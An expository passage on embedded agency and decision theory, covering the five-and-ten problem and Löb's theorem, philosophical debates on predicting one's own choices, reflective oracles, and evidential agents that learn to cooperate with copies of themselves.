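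Keeping the plan without its reason also makes it harder for the robot to know when to change the plan. If it sees a porter step out of the left-hand lift at 3 pm, it can't tell whether the engineers have cancelled the closure or it had planned around something else, such as a broken floor panel. Rosie could recognize that her plan was unnecessary because she remembered the assumption behind it, that the tube had burned out. If the robot had used a few more bits of memory to store "right-hand lift, because the left is closed", seeing the porter would have given it a reason to reconsider.

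## Choosing when the choice is part of what is predicted

Suppose the hospital robot always keeps its plans and knows this about itself. If it has planned to use the right-hand lift, it can predict that it will. To check whether the plan is still good, it has to work out what would happen if it took the left-hand lift, but its model implies that it won't. Alexei, the video-game player from the first section, doesn't have this problem, because he is not part of the game he is modelling.

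### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant reduce the difficulty to a choice between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, for an agent that cares only about money. It should obviously take the ten. A common way to compare options is to ask how likely each outcome is, given each action. The probability of outcome $B$ given action $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

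Suppose the agent has studied its own program and is certain that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then 0, so the formula gives 0/0 for every outcome of taking the five. This does no harm here, since the agent takes the ten anyway. But an agent that is certain it will take the five gets 0/0 for the ten, so it can't discover its mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. It has the text of its own program and of the program that represents its world, which pays out whichever note the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the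 agent always takes the five, even though one would expect the search to fail.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems that can describe their own proofs, as arithmetic can. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

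1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten. In logic, an "if" sentence whose first part is false counts as true, so "if the agent takes the ten it gets 0" is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this, because the argument so far uses only the text of the two programs.
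6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The search finds this proof, and the agent takes the five.

The sixth step is surprising because it turns a supposition into a fact. Löb's proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and combining this proof with the proof of S gives a proof of P. By step 5, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true, which is what S means. This proves S, so S is provable and P follows.

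The agent has made no logical error. P is true because the agent never takes the ten, and thinking for longer doesn't change this. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. They also describe an agent that looks through short proofs first and acts on any proof about the results of its actions. In this simple world it takes the ten, because it quickly proves that the ten pays 10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer in worlds that are harder to predict. In a world that pays the same amounts but is difficult to analyse, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

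### Uncertainty and random trials

No agent can be certain that its hardware will work. Allowing for this uncertainty removes the 0/0 but may replace it with a misleading number. Suppose an agent at a fork always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens once in a million trips. Because it goes right only when it is damaged, it expects a trip to the right to go badly, even if the right-hand path is better for an agent in working order. If it goes left because of that expectation, it has reasoned badly.

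A better remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, say one time in 100. It then learns from experience what each action leads to, and soon finds that taking the ten pays more. The agent must not be able to predict when it will act at random. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and not apply what it learned to its ordinary choices.

Even this can mislead the agent, because an action may have different results as a rare exception than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her program. She might get away with a random theft, because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but if her policy is to steal, the interviewer will see that and won't hire her.

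People solve the five-and-ten problem easily because they have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so they can ask what would happen if a different agent were in its place. An engineer can do the same for the hospital robot by giving it a model in which its next action is an open input. This works well enough for choosing a lift, but it is less reliable if the hospital has a second robot running the same program, since whatever makes one robot choose differently may also affect the other.

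### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Another response is that the agent should not predict its own choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should not assign probabilities to the options the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The thesis applies only to the agent's current choice, so the agent can still predict what other people will do.

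One argument for it concerns bets, which decision theorists often use to measure how confident someone is. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that you will go for a run tonight, and somebody offers you a ticket that pays 100 dollars if you do. You may well pay 60 dollars for it, even though a 30% chance of winning would make it worth only 30, because you can buy the ticket and then go for the run. The price you would pay therefore depends on how much you dislike running and doesn't measure how likely you thought you were to run.

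Spohn also argued that such probabilities have no use. To compare running with staying at home, you need to know how good each would be if you did it, not how likely you are to do it.

Levi's main concern was what counts as an option. If you are certain that you won't do something, you can't treat it as open to you. Suppose you know your preferences and are certain that you will choose rationally. You could then eliminate everything except the best option, which would leave nothing for a rule of rational choice to exclude. Levi concluded that you can't assume, while deliberating, that you will choose rationally.

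James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002, and Alan Hájek later defended the opposite of Levi's thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Critics of Levi's thesis can answer that the example of the run shows a fault in the method of measurement. The agent may still have a probability for the choice, just as water has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it and gives a wrong reading.

Probabilities for one's own acts can also be useful. Someone still choosing between jobs in two cities may have to decide today whether to renew her lease, and that decision depends partly on how likely she is to take each job.

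Levi's argument about options is strong only when the agent is certain what it will do. If you are 95% confident that you will take the ten, you can still take the five. Certainty also produces 0/0, so an agent could avoid both problems by keeping some doubt about its choice while still predicting it, although the cosmic ray example shows that not every kind of doubt will help.

Joyce agrees with part of the thesis. He thinks a deliberating agent may have probabilities for her own acts but need not base them on the evidence she had beforehand. Forming most other beliefs this way would be unreasonable, so his view needs an explanation.

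### Decisions as predictions that make themselves true

The philosopher J. David Velleman and Ismael both explain such choices by treating a decision as a prediction that makes itself true. Ismael returns to the machine that can't correctly say whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If someone instead asks it "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it gives will be true, so evidence doesn't dictate which to give. If the answers have different consequences, the machine can give the one whose consequences it prefers.

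According to Ismael, "What will I decide?" is a question of this kind for the person deciding. Other people may find it hard to answer, but whatever she decides will be the correct answer. She can't answer it by waiting to see what happens, because there is usually no answer until she decides.

Deciding to do something is different from doing it. Suppose Priya gets up at six on 70% of the mornings when she has decided to, and on 10% of other mornings. This record doesn't determine what she should decide tonight, but once she has decided to get up at six, she can use it to predict that she has a 70% chance of doing so. Ismael holds that decisions affect predictions without being constrained by them. Deciding to raise one's hand strongly affects the prediction that it will go up, but decisions have a negligible effect on predictions about the sunrise.

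She uses this to answer the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's question about how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going to go for a walk". Saying the second to oneself helps make it true, so it is an intention as well as a prediction.

The same account explains what went wrong with the proof-searching agent. The agent could have made either "I will take the five" or "I will take the ten" true by deciding on it, so it should have compared the results and chosen the ten. Instead, it acted on a prediction that was true only because the agent acted on it. Ismael advises treating one's decision as a free variable and then forming expectations from it. That would give the right answer, but an engineer would still need to work out how to build an agent that can do this while knowing its own program.

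### Whether this explains free choice

Velleman used the idea to explain why we feel free. In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), he argued that we are entitled to predict any of several actions because whichever we predict will come true, and that we mistake this for our actions being causally undetermined. If he is right, the feeling of freedom is no evidence against determinism.

Ismael says she has avoided drawing conclusions about free will, but she makes a stronger claim than Velleman's. She thinks we can decide without being constrained by evidence and can defy any prediction we hear, and that this ability has a good claim to be the sense in which we are free. She contrasts this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's argument that we seem free to ourselves because we can't in general learn what we will decide with less calculation than deciding takes. Ismael replies that a faster method would not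 help, because you could learn its result and then do the opposite.

Rovelli finds her account of the open future convincing and applies it to a chess computer. The computer is deterministic, but it evaluates many possible continuations of the game, and its calculations help determine which of them occurs. He says the future is literally open for the computer in this sense.

The example shows the limits of the account, since few people would call a chess computer free. The account explains why an agent's evidence need not settle a question the agent has yet to decide. But a machine that displayed a random word would also be right about what it was going to display, so a choice must involve more than a prediction that can't fail. In Ismael's version, the agent selects the answer based on its preferences. A skeptic about free will can then ask whether we are free if earlier causes gave us those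 preferences.

Price, in *The practical arrow*, finds a different gap in Ismael's account, which he argues does not fully explain why we can affect the future but not the past. He thinks the explanation also has to include our own orientation in time as agents. He distinguishes agents from observers, including observers that refer to themselves, more sharply than Ismael does.

### Why two AIXI agents fall outside each other's hypotheses

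An agent faces a further difficulty when somebody else is predicting its choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even rock-paper-scissors can lead to a paradox if both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance. If one player foresees rock and plans paper, the other may foresee that and switch to scissors.

Bayesian agents have a related problem when they learn to predict each other. Their priors need to contain a grain of truth, meaning a positive probability for what the other agent will actually do. Suppose each agent has a list of policies the other might follow, and works out its own best policy from that list. The first agent's best policy may be missing from the second agent's list. If an engineer adds it, the second agent's beliefs change, and its best policy may become one that is missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy may then change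 the first agent's best policy, and so on. The engineer needs lists that already include the best policies the agents will derive from them.

AIXI's list of environments is enormous, but it has the same fault. It contains environments whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that only rise toward the true values, though the program cannot determine how much further they will rise. A program can approximate AIXI's predictions of its observations in the same way, but choosing an action is harder. If the estimated values so far are 0.50 for left and 0.48 for right, either may still increase, so the program may never be able to determine which action is better.

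As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, this is why an AIXI's list of worlds doesn't include one that contains a second AIXI. The two agents might still predict each other well, but the usual theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Reflective oracles

An oracle that answered questions only about ordinary programs would not solve this, because an agent that used it might be unable to predict another agent that also used it. Reflective oracles, which the first section introduced, don't have this limit. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described them in 2015.

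Each question to the oracle asks whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number $q$. If the program always produces an output, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than $q$, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than $q$, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly $q$, it may answer at random.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ is less than 1/2, then $1-x$ is greater than 1/2 and the oracle should always answer "yes", which contradicts $x < 1/2$. If $x$ is greater than 1/2, the oracle should always answer "no", which contradicts $x > 1/2$.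 So $x$ must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some set of answers is consistent for all programs at once. They used a fixed-point argument, like the one that shows a public forecast can be correct.

The same method works for agents that predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether heads would be better for it, and shows heads if the answer is "yes". Whenever both answers are definite, one player would have done better by showing the other side. If the oracle answers "yes" to each player half the time, heads and tails are equally good for both, so random answers are allowed. The resulting play is the game's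 Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

An agent that chooses this way is a program that uses the oracle, so if its hypotheses include every such program, it has a grain of truth about other agents of its own kind. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) develops this idea and proves that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program could keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess stopped changing, but could not detect that the guess was final.

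The agents have to share one oracle, which partly determines how they coordinate. Suppose two drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road. One consistent oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and the rules don't favour either oracle.

### Predicting one's own actions as part of the world

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself, but its hypotheses still describe an environment without the agent. In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google and several universities proposed an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes. Each universe specifies what the agent will do as well as what it will perceive. If $h$ is the history so far, $a$ an action and $e$ what the agent might perceive next, its prediction is

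$$\rho(e \mid h,a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h,a)\,\lambda(e \mid h,a)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a universe and $w$ is the probability the agent gives it. In AIXI, the corresponding probability depends only on the history. But $w$ also depends on the action $a$, because an action is evidence about which universe the agent is in. For example, if the universe contains a copy of the agent, the agent's action shows what the copy is doing.

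Choosing the action with the best results according to this formula is a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcomes it is evidence for. Causal decision theory counts only outcomes the action would cause. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory because it allows new kinds of cooperation and fits present AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

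The agent can also plan using predictions of its own behaviour. One version of the agent looks only one step ahead and estimates the value of everything later by predicting what it will do. As it learns that it keeps choosing better actions than it had predicted, it starts to predict those improvements too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions, agents that plan a few steps ahead in this way approach the results of unlimited planning.

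The formula still gives 0/0 for an action that has zero probability in every universe. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every possible history to have a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition. Every prediction is then well defined, but not necessarily sensible. If the agent takes the five only in the random universe, it predicts the payment for doing so entirely from a universe where payments are random.

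### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and knows this. The payoffs are:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gets the agent 1 more whatever the copy does, and the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, and both defect and get 1. But the copy will do whatever the agent does, so the only possible results are 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, and so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating.

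Meulemans and colleagues also work through a case in which two identical agents don't know that they are copies. They play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. At the start, each agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same range of policies as its own.

Let $\beta$ be the agent's current probability that the other agent is a copy. Cooperating yields 1 more than defecting if the other agent is a copy, and 1 less if it is independent. The agent therefore cooperates when $\beta$ is above 1/2.

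Identical moves are evidence of copying. Let $m$ be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made all the moves so far. If the players are copies, one policy has to fit those moves, and if they are independent, two policies have to fit them. By Bayes' rule,

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and $m$ halves with each of the first few rounds.

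| Round | $m$ before the round | Probability of a copy | What both agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | defect |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18% | defect |
| 3 | 1/4 | 31% | defect |
| 4 | 1/8 | 47% | defect |
| 5 | 1/16 | 64% | cooperate |

The agents go on cooperating, because further identical moves can't lower the probability that the other agent is a copy. This result depends on the prior. If policies that always defect against a defector have a combined prior probability of 1/4, $m$ never falls below 1/4 while both agents are defecting. The probability of a copy then stays at or below 31%, and the agents defect forever, even though they are still identical.

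Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. This is a good reason to take copies seriously, but it does not determine $\alpha$. Each pair of different agents is less probable than a pair of copies, but there are many more such pairs and their probabilities add up.

### Embedded equilibria

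To describe where such agents end up, Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium. It has two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are related to those of others.
- What happens never contradicts those beliefs.

Both permanent cooperation and permanent defection can meet these conditions in the game between copies. If the agents believe their own choices are unrelated to the others' choices, the equilibrium leads to the same behaviour as some Nash equilibrium. Cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, so it depends on the agents believing that their choices are related.

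The second condition tests only an agent's beliefs about actions it takes. Suppose we replace the copy with a simple program that defects for four rounds and then cooperates whatever the agent does. The agent in the table sees the same moves as it would from a copy, so it cooperates from the fifth round on and gets 2 each time. It could get 3 by defecting, but it expects to get only 1, so it never tries.

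Exact equilibria raise the 0/0 problem again, because an agent that is certain to cooperate needs some belief about what would follow if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues supply one by taking a limit. Suppose that the players both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. Given that the agent defects, the other player defects with probability $\varepsilon/\varepsilon = 1$, however small $\varepsilon$ is, so the agent does better by cooperating.

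The answer changes if we take a different limit. Suppose both players cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the agent alone defects with probability $\varepsilon$. Given that the agent defects, the other player is certain to cooperate, so defecting yields 3. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this description and the previous one both approach a world in which everyone cooperates, and nothing that happens in that world shows which limit is correct.

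In an embedded equilibrium, agents do not choose their own limits. They all share one probability distribution that specifies how their policies may be related, for example because a designer built them as copies, and they use it to judge actions that nobody takes. Sharing the distribution makes their expectations consistent with each other, but how good those expectations are depends on the distribution supplied. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but the reverse does not always hold.

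Critics of evidential decision theory would object to the whole approach. Suppose that robots with failing batteries tend to prefer the lift to the ramp, although using the lift does the battery no harm. A robot that treats its choice as evidence about its battery might take the ramp to avoid learning that the battery is failing, even though this wouldn't help the battery. Defenders reply that the robot can usually detect its preference before it acts, so the choice gives it no further evidence. Cooperation between copies is harder for the critics to dismiss, because agents that cooperate because they treat their own choice as evidence of their copy's choice do earn more than pairs that defect.

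### What the theorems assume

The main theorem about these agents is that, in repeated games, they come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium. It assumes that they can observe each other's actions, know their own payoffs, can plan without limit, and have priors that contain a grain of truth. The last assumption is hard to satisfy because the true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its prior. Joint AIXI, from the first section, does not satisfy it because its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour.

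Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can be extended to meet this requirement. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which can consistently predict universes containing agents that use the same predictor. These results are about ideal agents, and Meulemans and colleagues list definitions and proofs as their contributions, not experiments.

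They suggest that their agent is a useful model of AI systems built on large language models, because those systems also predict actions and observations in a single sequence. The similarity is real, but such a system has limited computing time, and nobody knows whether what it learned in training amounts to a prior with a grain of truth. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't show that two copies of such a system would cooperate.
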